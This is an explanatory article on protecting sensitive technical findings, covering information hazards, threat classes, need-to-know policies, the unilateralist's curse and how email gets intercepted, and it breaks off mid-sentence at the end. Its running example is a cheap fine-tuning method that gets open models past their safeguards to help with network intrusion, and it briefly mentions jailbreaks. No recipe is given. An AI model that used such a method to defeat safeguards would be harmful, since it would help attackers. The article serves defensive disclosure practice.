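# Secure Handling of Sensitive Technical Findings: Offline Communication, Identity Checks and Disclosure

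## What makes a finding sensitive and what must be protected

Some technical findings could do harm if the wrong people learned them. Examples include an unfixed flaw in widely used software and an inexpensive method for making an AI system better at something dangerous. The people who find these things usually have to tell someone so that others can fix the problem or take precautions, but each additional person who knows makes a leak more likely. Governments, software security researchers and, more recently, AI companies have developed ways to manage this tradeoff, drawing on military secrecy and cryptography.

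Suppose Ruth, an independent researcher, experiments on small AI models that anyone can download. She finds a training method that costs a few hundred dollars and makes the models better at long technical tasks. It also makes it much easier to get their help breaking into computer networks, which their developers had tried to prevent. The method fits on half a page. Ruth thinks a large laboratory should know about it before someone less careful finds it, and she wants to tell Daniel, who leads safety work at one. She has never met him, and knows his name from papers and his address from a web page.

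Ruth has to decide who should know, including among her own collaborators and Daniel's colleagues. She also has to choose whether to contact Daniel by email, encrypted messaging app or phone, or take a train to meet him in person. Someone else may answer as Daniel, and he has just as little reason to believe that Ruth is who she says she is. Sooner or later one of them will want to publish, and they will need to decide when and how much.

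### Information hazards

The general term for what Ruth holds is "information hazard". In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defined it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. His definition excludes false information, though that does harm too. Although Bostrom defined the hazard as a risk, in practice people use the term for true information that could cause harm if it spread or reached someone willing to misuse it.

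The word "infohazard" is commonly used in two senses. In one, the information harms the person who hears it, as a spoiler for a novel mildly does. In the other, it harms other people. The short post *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* illustrates the second sense with an imaginary recipe for nuclear weapons made from household materials: one person might profit from knowing it, but society would much prefer that nobody did. The post proposes keeping "infohazard" for harm to the hearer and using "exfohazard" for harm through spread. Liu and Writer, in *Can knowledge hurt you?*, credit the newer term to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* disagrees with this split, because Bostrom's older, broader definition covers both senses and harm to the hearer is only a subset. Nearly all the cases that matter for technical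 findings involve harm through spread; Ruth, for example, loses nothing by knowing her own method.

The spread of a sensitive finding has caused harm before. In the 1990s someone anonymously published a simpler way to synthesise the opioid fentanyl, and illegal laboratories used it to make far more of the drug. Liu and Writer say this contributed to the current overdose crisis.

Convergence Analysis suggests using "potential information hazard" instead of "information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, since otherwise all of biology would qualify. Ruth has a specific reason, because she has watched the dangerous capability become easier to obtain.

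The amount of information that must leak to cause harm varies. Bostrom separates data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, where the general idea is enough for a capable person to fill in the rest. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps an imitator. There are also attention hazards, where the facts are public but drawing attention to them shows an adversary where to look. Concealing information can also draw attention to it. The second public edition of the 1945 Smyth report, the official account of the American atomic bomb project, omitted a few sentences from the first about an effect that had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford. According to Liu and Writer, Soviet researchers noticed the omission and concluded that the effect mattered. Ruth faces the same risk. If she announces that she has found a cheap method with a dangerous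 side effect but cannot say more, every reader learns that such a method exists.

### Which findings qualify

In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, signed an agreement to share certain sensitive findings with one another. *FMF Information Sharing* describes what the agreement covers, including vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards), threats (likely attackers and how they might get in), and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or offensive hacking. A vulnerability is dangerous until it is fixed, but a working attack design can stay dangerous after any single fix because an attacker may adapt it to another target.

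Ruth's finding is a capability method, and methods that people apply after the main training run need particular care because they are cheap. A small team, or one person, can use them to strengthen a publicly available model without paying to train one from scratch.

The tools of safety work can also be sensitive. To find out whether a model can help with something dangerous, testers have to draw the capability out of it, and detailed instructions for doing so also serve as instructions for misuse. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what government AI safety institutes should share with their foreign counterparts. Thurnherr puts detailed test methods in a grey area because sharing them would let more institutes run the tests, but a leak would help malicious users obtain the capabilities being tested for. Test results can steer a competitor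 towards a line of research it would otherwise have ignored. Detailed reports of break-ins at AI companies can show other thieves where to try. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly favoured releasing general conclusions widely while keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies.

Two further considerations determine how much effort to put into protecting a finding: how large an effect the information could have, and how many other people already know it or soon will. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects on long-term risks, summarises earlier writing on both. If three other groups will reach a powerful finding by spring, building defences matters more than keeping it secret. Ruth has no good way to estimate how many others know or soon will, which is one reason she wants Daniel's opinion.

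### Why an idea is harder to guard than a file

An AI company's most valuable file holds a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares guarding weights with guarding algorithmic insights, which are techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. The report, from the research organisation RAND, builds on RAND's 2024 study of weight security.

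A company can keep weights on a few servers and forbid copies on laptops, which removes whole categories of attack. It can't confine an insight this way, because the same training recipe may exist in code, an internal document, a slide and the memories of six people, and each form can be stolen in a different way. Some insights run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which makes them a little harder to steal. Others take only a few sentences, and length is not a reliable guide to importance. Workshop participants told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that the idea behind the transformer, the design used in today's language models, was compact enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

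Nobody can take back an idea once someone else has understood it. A company can't recall a stolen copy of a file either, but when an employee who had permission to hold a copy leaves, the company can delete that copy. The employee still keeps what they understood from it. Nonlinear passes on the general lesson that a secret can become public at any time, while a public fact hardly ever becomes secret again, which argues for caution when in doubt.

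A thief with the right hardware can use stolen weights immediately. A stolen insight is useful only with computing power, data and skilled engineers, but it then improves every later model the thief builds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a factor of roughly 2.8 per year. An adversary without enough chips could make up part of the shortage by stealing methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights deserve guarding, and they call the question of whether to spread or control general improvements highly contested.

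If the charge holds, a criminal case from October 2026 shows that private conversations can be a target. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reported that US prosecutors had charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in a port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

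The RAND comparison is based mostly on expert judgement. In May 2025, RAND held a workshop in San Francisco with 20 specialists in AI research, safety, hardware and software security, ten in person and ten contributing in their own time. The researchers also conducted follow-up interviews and scanned the academic, commercial and government literature, including past espionage cases. The specialists gave yes-or-no ratings of whether each kind of attack was feasible and whether defenders could counter it. The researchers pooled these ratings into five-point scores and looked for areas where attackers had the advantage over defenders. The scores reflect the specialists' opinions at the time and do not measure how often thefts happen.

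### Threat models and five classes of adversary

No one can guard a finding against everybody, however much they spend, so security work starts with a threat model, which states what to protect, from whom, and what resources the adversary is assumed to have. For example, "Keep the method from criminal groups with a million dollars until the laboratories have a countermeasure" is close to a threat model because it specifies the adversary, their resources and when the effort may stop, while "Keep the method secret" specifies only what to protect.

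Brass-Gershovich and colleagues classify adversaries by their resources, using five classes from RAND's 2024 study, which they call operational capacities (OC). They match each class with a security level and draw on a catalogue of 44 attack routes.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks |
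| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

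The classes describe operations rather than the organisations that run them. The most capable states can each run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Insiders are placed in OC3, although they may have almost no money, because their access makes up for a small budget and because stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping other OC3 operations.

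While only Ruth knows about her method, her realistic adversary is an OC1 or OC2 hacker who gets into her laptop by luck. That changes when she writes to Daniel, because his laboratory has enemies that she does not. AI companies plainly expect such enemies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites a workforce data firm's figures showing that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence by mid-November 2026, after 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. A former FBI operative told Ma's magazine, *Fortune*, that an approach to an executive rarely opens with a request for secrets and may begin at a conference or over drinks. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, which warns of people who apply for jobs under false identities. To Daniel, a stranger with a fascinating secret who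 wants to talk privately looks much like the people his security team has told him to avoid.

### Confidentiality, authenticity and integrity

Ruth's message needs three separate kinds of protection. Confidentiality means only the intended people can read it. Authenticity means it comes from the person it appears to come from. Integrity means nobody has changed it on the way.

Any of these protections can hold without the others. If Ruth encrypts her half page perfectly but sends it to an impostor, no eavesdropper can read it, but the impostor now has the method. If someone alters a single number in the text, Daniel may test the wrong method, find nothing and stop worrying. RAND's study deals mainly with confidentiality, but authenticity is often harder to establish between two people who have never met.

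### Keys, hashes, endpoints and metadata

Most tools for these jobs use public-key cryptography. Daniel's software creates two linked keys. He gives the public key to anyone who asks and keeps the private key to himself. Only the private key can decrypt what Ruth encrypts with the public key, so they don't need to share a secret beforehand. Daniel's software can also use the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. The check fails if even one character of the message changes, so a valid signature supports both authenticity and integrity. However, it doesn't prove that the key belongs to Daniel. If an impostor publishes a key under his name and Ruth encrypts a message with it, the impostor can read the message.

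A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, written as 64 characters. The same text always produces the same digest, changing a comma produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts with the same digest. Ruth can therefore send Daniel a long file by one route and read him its digest by another. If his computer gets the same 64 characters from the file, the file arrived unaltered.

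An endpoint is a device on which someone writes or reads a message, so the message exists there unencrypted. End-to-end encryption keeps the servers in between from reading the content, because only the communicating devices can decrypt it. It does not protect against malicious software on Ruth's laptop or a passenger in the next seat who can see her screen. Each colleague Daniel forwards the half page to adds at least one endpoint, and often a phone and a backup as well.

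Metadata is data about a communication other than its content, such as who wrote to whom, when, how often and how much. Encryption usually leaves much of it visible to someone. Suppose an observer can see only that an unknown researcher wrote to a laboratory's safety lead on a Sunday night, that he answered within four minutes, and that he then called two people in security. The observer already has good reason to take an interest in the researcher's laptop, even without having read any of the method.

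## Deciding who may know

Before Ruth contacts Daniel, she has to decide what to tell the people she already works with. The usual starting point is need-to-know, the rule that a person receives information only if their task requires it. Someone still has to judge who needs what, and the people who already know may disagree.

### Conjecture's policy

The AI safety company Conjecture faced this problem soon after it started in 2022. Its researchers studied AI models to make them safer, and they expected to come across ways of making the models more powerful. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) set out who could learn about such findings. It applied only to information that could speed up progress towards artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work), such as a new technique for training networks faster. Conjecture also wanted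 to hide its interest in techniques that others had already published, because that interest would draw attention to them.

Every project at Conjecture was secret, private or public. Only people named on a list could know about a secret project, though some of them could work elsewhere. A private project was open to certain groups, such as everyone at Conjecture and at one other organisation, and anyone could hear about a public project. Conjecture advised staff to use the private level sparingly because its boundaries were often unclear. Where possible, it labelled whole projects rather than single ideas, because people can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. It accepted that this would make some harmless material secret.

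Each secret or private project had an access document, with a list of who knew about the project and a whitelist of facts they could discuss more freely. Everyone who knew a secret had to agree in writing before a fact went on the whitelist, and the fact then counted as private. If Ruth's project were a secret at Conjecture, for example, the group might whitelist the fact that she works on training methods for small models. Conjecture acknowledged that the access document was itself a minor security risk, because a thief who found it would know whom to approach.

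Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, was its appointed infohazard coordinator and had access to every secret and private project. Staff could bring him their doubts. When someone started a project, Leahy and the project lead discussed what information it covered, where that information already existed, who knew it and who should. They then chose a level of secrecy. Anyone could ask for a project to begin as secret, and Leahy needed a good reason to refuse. Conjecture wanted starting in secret to be the default for any new technical project that could conceivably improve AI capabilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, had made a similar decision in 2018 to keep most of its new research unpublished. Conjecture also preferred speech to writing for anything secret or private.

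A member who wanted to share a secret with another person first told the project lead and then the rest of the group. If someone objected, the coordinator decided. He could also veto a unanimous choice, but only if he knew something the group did not.

Relaxing a project's secrecy took more agreement than tightening it. A secret project could become private only if every member and the coordinator agreed. A private project could become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. Making a project secret required the agreement of only the coordinator and, in most cases, the project lead. Conjecture advised making this change carefully, to avoid drawing attention to the project.

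The penalty for a deliberate breach was immediate dismissal, even for senior leaders. The coordinator decided whether a breach was deliberate and had to be open about the verdict with everyone who knew the secret. If Leahy himself was the suspect, the next person in a fixed line of succession would judge the case, perhaps with outside reviewers. Conjecture treated honest mistakes differently because it wanted staff to report them quickly. An employee who let something slip in conversation was supposed to tell the project lead and the coordinator before going back to the listeners. This order makes sense because asking people to forget a remark tells them it mattered.

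Conjecture designed these rules to prevent accidental leaks and left defence against spies to other policies. A spy who got a job there and got onto an access list could have followed every rule before stealing the information.

The policy is probably no longer in force, since Leahy announced in March 2026 that Conjecture was winding down. It's hard to tell how the rules changed while the company was running. Conjecture planned to review them every quarter, but the second version on its website, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), is dated the same month as the original. It differs mainly in giving the line of succession by job title and leaving out the possible outside advisers whom the original named.

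Some commenters on the forum where Conjecture also posted the policy doubted that it would work smoothly. One warned that consulting outsiders could stretch a decision from days to months. Another pointed out that the more people knew a secret, the harder it became to get the unanimous agreement needed to relax it. Commenters also suggested that the coordinator should answer simple sharing requests the same day, and that two people should know all the secrets, because a chief executive who holds them alone has nobody to discuss strategy with.

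### How the chance of a leak grows

Conjecture used simple arithmetic to explain why it would not tell every employee everything. If each of *n* people independently keeps all the secrets with probability *p*, the probability that all of them do is *p*ⁿ. Conjecture gave results for 30 people, and the same formula applies to five.

| Chance that each person keeps all secrets | Chance that all 5 do | Chance that all 30 do |
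|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

To keep the chance of a leak below 10%, Ruth can have a group of ten if each member is 99% reliable, but only two if each is 95% reliable. The risk also grows with time. If each person has a 99% chance of keeping the secret in any given year, a group of 30 has only about a 5% chance of keeping it for ten years.

The percentages are illustrative rather than measured. The formula also assumes that each person's chance of leaking is independent of everyone else's, which is doubtful. Conjecture lists long-running secrets, frightening projects and the exclusion of trusted friends among the things that make leaks more likely, and each of these can affect a whole team at once.

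Suppose half of all projects are calm and half are stressful. Each member is 99% reliable on a calm project and 91% reliable on a stressful one, so the average is still 95%. But the chance that all 30 members keep the secret is about 40%, rather than 21%, because the leaks are concentrated in the stressful projects. With five people, the chance barely changes, from 77% to 79%. So if people share the same pressures, the simple formula overstates the chance of at least one leak in a large group. The formula could also understate that chance. People may take less care as the group grows, because a widely shared secret feels less secret, and then each member's reliability, *p*, falls with every new member.

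A recent case at OpenAI may be an example of connected leaks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*, reported that the company had parted with two safety researchers and a research programme manager. A person familiar with the matter said the three had given an outside group that tests AI models details about the company, including some about how its systems are built. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that sensitive information was mishandled outside its procedures. If this account is right, the three departures involved one outside group and probably a shared reason, so counting them as three independent failures would be a mistake.

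The former employees, however, say the dismissals could discourage staff from raising concerns and from working with independent experts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). Part of the disagreement seems to be about who should decide what outside testers need to know. The leak formula counts every disclosure as a lapse, but people sometimes disclose things because they think it is right.

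### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg studied this kind of disclosure in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They consider a group of well-meaning people, any one of whom can take an action that affects everybody. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the action would do more good than harm. If everyone acts on their own judgement, the action happens as soon as one person thinks it worthwhile, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

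Suppose Ruth and four collaborators know her method. Each privately scores the value of publishing it, with negative numbers meaning net harm. The scores are −8, −5, −4, −1 and +2, for an average of −3.2. Four of the five are against publishing, but the fifth posts the half page anyway, though nobody was careless or had bad intentions.

The problem gets worse as the group grows, by the same arithmetic as for leaks. Suppose that publishing really would be harmful, and that each person independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 41% with five people and 96% with 30. If the five held a vote and all respected the result, the chance of a wrong majority would be below 1%.

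Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest three ways to reduce the curse. The most natural is for the group to talk before anyone acts, so that its members can share evidence and find errors. This isn't always possible. Ruth, for example, cannot consult strangers who have found the same method on their own, and any of them could publish it.

A person can also correct for the curse on their own. In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most, so careful bidders bid less than their own estimate. Similarly, the collaborator at +2 should notice that four informed people have had the same opportunity to publish and have not taken it, which is evidence that +2 is too high.

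People can defer to a procedure, even when they disagree with the result. They might follow a majority vote or let an institution decide. These are ways to apply what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call the principle of conformity. Roughly, people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, until the action is about as likely as it would be if the group had to decide together.

A serious objection to deciding by vote is that much of what people now regard as progress began with dissidents whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped. Voting also helps much less when everyone makes the same mistake. If five collaborators all trust the same faulty test of a method, their combined votes are little better than one person's opinion.

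The curse works in reverse when any one person can block an action, since the most pessimistic person then decides. Conjecture's rule for making a project public had this effect. If publication would be beneficial and each of five members independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the group blocks it 41% of the time. That risk may be acceptable for a finding like Ruth's, because the group can reconsider a refusal later but can't take back a publication.

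### A committee with a public log

A review committee is another way to stop the most optimistic person from deciding alone. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes one as part of a wider code for AI safety research. Researchers would normally publish their code, data and tests, and the committee would have to approve any restriction.

The committee would have at least three members: the study's lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. If the subject involved proprietary knowledge, a company could use its own safety team in place of the outside expert. It would still need a named external reviewer if the study claimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophic or deceptive failure. Claims that would justify releasing an AI system or inform government decisions would go to a standing board that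 keeps minutes, like the ethics boards that review medical experiments.

For every restriction the committee would fill in and sign a five-part template. For Ruth's method it might look like this:

1. **Threat model:** criminals could use the method to get a freely available model to help them break into networks.
2. **Plausibility and size of harm:** the method costs a few hundred dollars, so many people could try it.
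3. **Possible mitigations:** Ruth could publish her measurements of the danger without the training recipe.
4. **Disclosure level:** only selected laboratories receive the recipe.
5. **Re-evaluation:** the committee looks again in six months, or sooner if the laboratories find a countermeasure.

A missing part would be grounds for refusing the restriction. The levels in part four come from what Navaie calls a disclosure ladder.

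| Level | What researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law permits, tests and overall results |
| L1, public with redactions | The same kinds of material without dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who agree to terms |
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the restriction and the reason for it now, and the material once the risk has fallen |

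The committee would also add an entry to a public log, giving the level, the re-evaluation date, the kinds of material withheld and the names of the members who signed. Anyone could challenge the restriction, the choice of committee members or a failure to lift the restriction after the date had passed. A committee with at least half new members would then review the case. Navaie hopes that signing by name will make people reason more carefully, and that the log will stop researchers from using "infohazard" as an excuse to hide whatever they like.

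This accountability makes the finding harder to keep secret. The reviewers need to understand the finding to judge it, so Ruth would have to tell at least two more people. If each of the three has a 95% chance of keeping the secret, the chance that they all do is 86%. The log is a bigger problem, because an entry about a withheld training method would create the same attention hazard as an announcement from Ruth. Navaie argues that publishing a restriction's existence and basic reason does not defeat it. That seems right for many attack details, but less so for a method as simple as Ruth's. A vaguer entry would reveal less, but it would also make the restriction harder for outsiders to challenge.

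No laboratory, journal or funder appears to have adopted the procedure. Navaie describes the code as a proposal that still needs validation, and a trial with a real institution is the last of four planned stages. Testing so far has consisted of scoring eight existing papers against the code's principles, which shows that people can apply the scoring scheme but not whether the committee would make good decisions. Navaie doubts that many laboratories will adopt the code on their own, because they would have to do extra reviews while their competitors did not. Conferences, funders or regulators could change this by making the code a condition of publication, funding or market access.

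### Compartments

A committee decides about one finding at a time, but a large AI company has many findings to protect and hundreds of employees who need access to some of them. It can divide the information into separate compartments, each with its own list of permitted people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how compartments get stricter over five security levels, one for each of the five classes of adversary.

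In one invented example, a company has found a much cheaper recipe for training its models. Dr. Chen, who chooses training data on another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. At level 1, the company has ordinary good security but no compartments, so she can open the recipe team's repository and read the whole recipe. Anyone who steals one employee's password can do the same.

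At level 2, need-to-know is an informal habit. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the recipe team, who sends a summary of how the efficiency varies with the data. She gets what she needs without seeing the recipe. But this protection relies on managers' judgement, and a careless manager could still send everything.

At Level 3, the habit becomes a formal system. Each compartment has a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own nondisclosure agreement, and software blocks everyone else. A researcher inside the recipe compartment writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a channel that records the transfer. If an employee starts collecting material from many compartments, the pattern of requests can trigger an alarm.

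Level 4 adds separate encryption keys for each compartment, so an intruder who controls all the servers belonging to Chen's team still can't read the recipe. Two people have to approve her request. Her copy of the summary carries a unique mark that would identify it if it leaked, and the operating system restricts any document she makes from that copy.

By level 5, the two teams work in different secure buildings, and nobody can belong to both compartments. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who cannot see technical content, and the summary arrives on a storage device that two people handle together. Staff who change compartments have to wait out a cooling-off period. The company buys equipment for different compartments through separate suppliers, in case an adversary has tampered with one supplier's equipment.

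When a company divides its knowledge into compartments, an adversary has to run a separate operation against each one, and a recruited insider can betray only one. This limits how much the company loses at once, but it does little to protect a single short idea, because everyone inside the compartment has all of it. Splitting Ruth's half page between two people would make it hard for either of them to test the method.

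Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the ban on working in two compartments particularly difficult for AI research, where people often need to combine insights from several areas. With ten sealed compartments, there are 45 pairs of topics that no ordinary researcher can compare. Chen's request is a fairly easy case because she knows what to ask for. She couldn't ask for a summary of an idea she had no reason to think existed, even if it would solve her problem.

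An AI coding assistant that can read a company's entire codebase may show an employee material from a compartment they have no permission to enter. The company can restrict the assistant's access as it does its staff's, but the assistant then has less information about the code it is supposed to help with.

The specialists whom RAND consulted agreed that protecting insights requires compartments, but they disagreed about whether the strictest measures are worth the loss of productivity and collaboration. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be disruptive. They disagreed mostly about whether a particular company's insights are valuable enough to justify the disruption.

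## How email, shared documents and messaging apps leak

Conjecture preferred speech to writing for anything secret. To see why, suppose Ruth takes the easiest route and emails her half page to Daniel.

### The path of one email

As Ruth types, her mail program saves drafts, usually on her provider's server as well as on her laptop. When she presses send, the provider keeps a copy in her Sent folder, and her phone downloads it too. The provider adds the words of the message to an index so that she can search for it. It also backs up her mailbox in case a disk fails.

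The provider's server then passes the message to the server that handles mail for Daniel's laboratory. It may first go through another company's filtering service, which opens it to look for spam and malicious attachments. The laboratory's server puts the message in Daniel's inbox, indexes it and backs it up. Many companies also keep a separate archive of all their mail for legal reasons. Daniel's laptop and phone each download a copy, and the phone may show the first two lines of the message on its locked screen.

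Daniel forwards the message to two colleagues. If each of the four people who now have the message has one copy on a server, one in a backup, one on a laptop and one on a phone, there are 16 readable copies. That doesn't count the drafts, the archive, Daniel's Sent folder or any replies that quote the original.

Ruth can delete only her own copies, and even then her provider's backup may keep the message for weeks. Daniel may not be able to delete his. If someone sues the laboratory, its lawyers can impose a legal hold, an instruction to preserve everything relevant to the case, and may later have to give some of it to the other side. Both mail servers also log who wrote to whom and when, and those logs can remain after the message is deleted.

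Most mail servers now encrypt their connections to one another with TLS, the protocol that also protects secure websites. TLS stops someone who taps the cable between two servers from reading the message, but it protects only one connection at a time. Ruth's laptop encrypts the message for her provider's server, which decrypts it, stores it and encrypts it again for the next server, so the 16 copies are as readable as they would be without TLS.

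An intruder on one of the servers can therefore read the mail despite the encryption. *Russian hackers compromised government email servers to steal NATO, EU correspondence* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a case that the Slovak security firm ESET attributed to Turla, a Russian espionage group. The group put malicious software on government mail servers in Romania and Kazakhstan. One component ran inside the service that processes each message, where it could select and copy messages as they passed through. In Romania, the hackers set the software to collect mail exchanged with NATO and EU institutions. Even perfect security on NATO's own servers could not have protected that correspondence, because the Romanian server handled the same messages. ESET could not tell how the hackers first got in or how much they took.

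### What PGP adds and what it leaves exposed

Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which dates from 1991, encrypts the message itself instead of the connection. Ruth's PGP program creates a random key for this one message and encrypts the half page with it. It then encrypts that key with Daniel's public key, so only his private key can recover it. The providers, the filtering service, the archive and the backups now hold only scrambled text. This is a large improvement if Ruth has Daniel's real public key, which she should confirm through a second channel.

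The subject line of an encrypted email usually stays readable, because ordinary email software looks for it outside the encrypted part. If Ruth's subject is "Cheap training method that defeats safeguards", she has given away much of what she wanted to hide. Some newer mail programs move the real subject inside the encrypted part and put a placeholder outside. The addresses, date and size of the message remain visible either way, since servers need the recipient's address to deliver it.

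If Daniel decrypts Ruth's PGP message and forgets to turn on encryption when he replies, his email program may quote her whole message in plain text. Ruth's program normally also encrypts a copy of the message key with her own public key so that she can read the message in her Sent folder. A thief who has the encrypted message can therefore open it with either person's private key.

PGP's most serious weakness for protecting a long-lived secret is that people often keep the same key for years. Suppose Daniel has used one key for eight years while someone collected his encrypted mail. If that person steals the private key from Daniel's laptop, they can read all of it. Replacing the key protects only future messages. Daniel could replace his key every month and destroy the old ones, but then he couldn't read his old mail either.

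### How intruders have got into mailboxes

In 2023, a hacking group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations without needing any of their users' passwords. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how. When someone logs in to Microsoft's online mail service, Microsoft's identity system gives their browser a token, which the mail server accepts in place of a password. The identity system signs each token with a private key so that the mail server can tell it is genuine. The group, which the board said had ties to China, had obtained one of these keys and could make its own tokens.

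Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and had planned to retire it in March 2021, but delayed doing so. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw in Microsoft's system made the key's tokens work for organisations' accounts too. This gave the group access to essentially any mailbox on the service. The group entered the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It had access to some for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

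The State Department noticed the intrusion first because it had paid for a premium licence that included logs of access to individual messages. Its security staff had used those logs to write an alert called Big Yellow Taxi. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June 2023 could have been normal, but they investigated anyway. Microsoft at first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or broken into devices, and took ten days to discover the forged tokens. When the board finished its review nine months later, it concluded that the intrusion was preventable, and Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key.

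In July 2026, the US National Security Agency and its partners in other countries described a more recent campaign that went through the mail software instead of the login system (*Russian State-Supported Cyber Actors Conduct Phishing Campaign Targeting Users of Zimbra*, 2026). The victim only had to view an email in a vulnerable version of Zimbra's webmail, whereas phishing normally involves tricking someone into clicking a link, opening a file or typing a password. A hidden script in the email, which the webmail page should have removed, ran as soon as the message appeared on the screen.

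The script then tried to send the attackers the victim's last 90 days of email, their password, their two-factor login codes and the organisation's address directory. It also tried to create a new passcode so the attackers could come back. From November 2025, the group sent some of these messages from accounts it had already broken into, so a reader who checked the sender's address would have found a real one. Satter (2026) reported in *US and allies say Russian hackers stole emails without social engineering* that the security firm Proofpoint called the technique a "half-click exploit". The group had compromised more than ten Western organisations, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Russian hackers can steal government emails without victims clicking a link*.

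The campaign began around July 2025 and Zimbra's maker released a fix that November, so for about four months the attackers were using a zero-day, a flaw with no fix yet. Individual zero-days cost between $10,000 and $2.5 million, according to figures Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take from RAND's 2024 study. The Zimbra group had previously relied on simple methods such as guessing common passwords and buying stolen ones. The agencies saw signs that the group had used AI to write the program that collected the stolen data, and suspected that its members lacked advanced programming skills.

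AI specialists have also been targets. KSL's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts*, a Reuters story from October 2026, describes emails that appeared to come from Lynne Parker, a former White House science official, and from other experts. The emails proposed a joint project on AI and then directed recipients to a website that stole passwords. Proofpoint blamed a Chinese group, based on the malware, internet infrastructure and choice of targets. China has long denied carrying out such operations. The campaign had fewer than ten targets. One of them, Alex Engler, thought his message was slightly off, asked other people in the field about it and learned that the sender was an impostor.

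None of these attackers had to decrypt traffic between mail servers. PGP would have kept them from reading the body of a stored message unless they had also stolen a private key, but they would still have learned who was writing to whom.

### Shared documents and RAND's 44 attack routes

Ruth might put the half page in an online document instead and send Daniel a link. Unlike with email, she can withdraw his access later. But if the document opens for anyone who has the link, a stranger can use a forwarded link too. Deleting a paragraph does not usually remove it from the document's history, where other editors can still find it. If a collaborator comments on the key step, the service may email everyone involved the comment and the sentence it refers to. Anyone who can read the document can also copy it, whatever Ruth does with the original.

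Stray copies like these are one of the 44 attack routes that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list. An organisation may guard its main copy of a finding while other copies sit in chat logs, email attachments, abandoned code, conference drafts or grant applications. The list has nine groups of routes, and the examples in the table apply them to Ruth's method.

| Group | Routes | How Ruth's method might leak |
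|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Malicious software gets onto her laptop because she put off an update |
| Compromising login details | 3 | A fake login page captures Daniel's password |
| Undermining access control | 2 | A thief forges login tokens with a stolen signing key |
| Going around access control | 2 | Someone finds an old copy in an unprotected folder |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | A coding assistant shows the method to the wrong colleague |
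| Human intelligence | 7 | A friendly stranger draws the idea out of a collaborator at a conference |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 9 | A hidden microphone records a discussion |
| Physical access | 9 | A thief takes Daniel's laptop from a hotel room |
| Supply chain | 4 | A software package that she installs contains hidden code |

Thirty-eight of the routes come from RAND's earlier work on model weights, and the other six are specific to ideas. One of these six is shoulder surfing, or looking at someone's screen in person. In experiments at 46 companies in 2016, hired testers captured sensitive information this way in 91% of their attempts, about half of which took less than 15 minutes.

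The specialists whom RAND consulted rated several routes as feasible for every class of adversary, including OC1, an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. These include:

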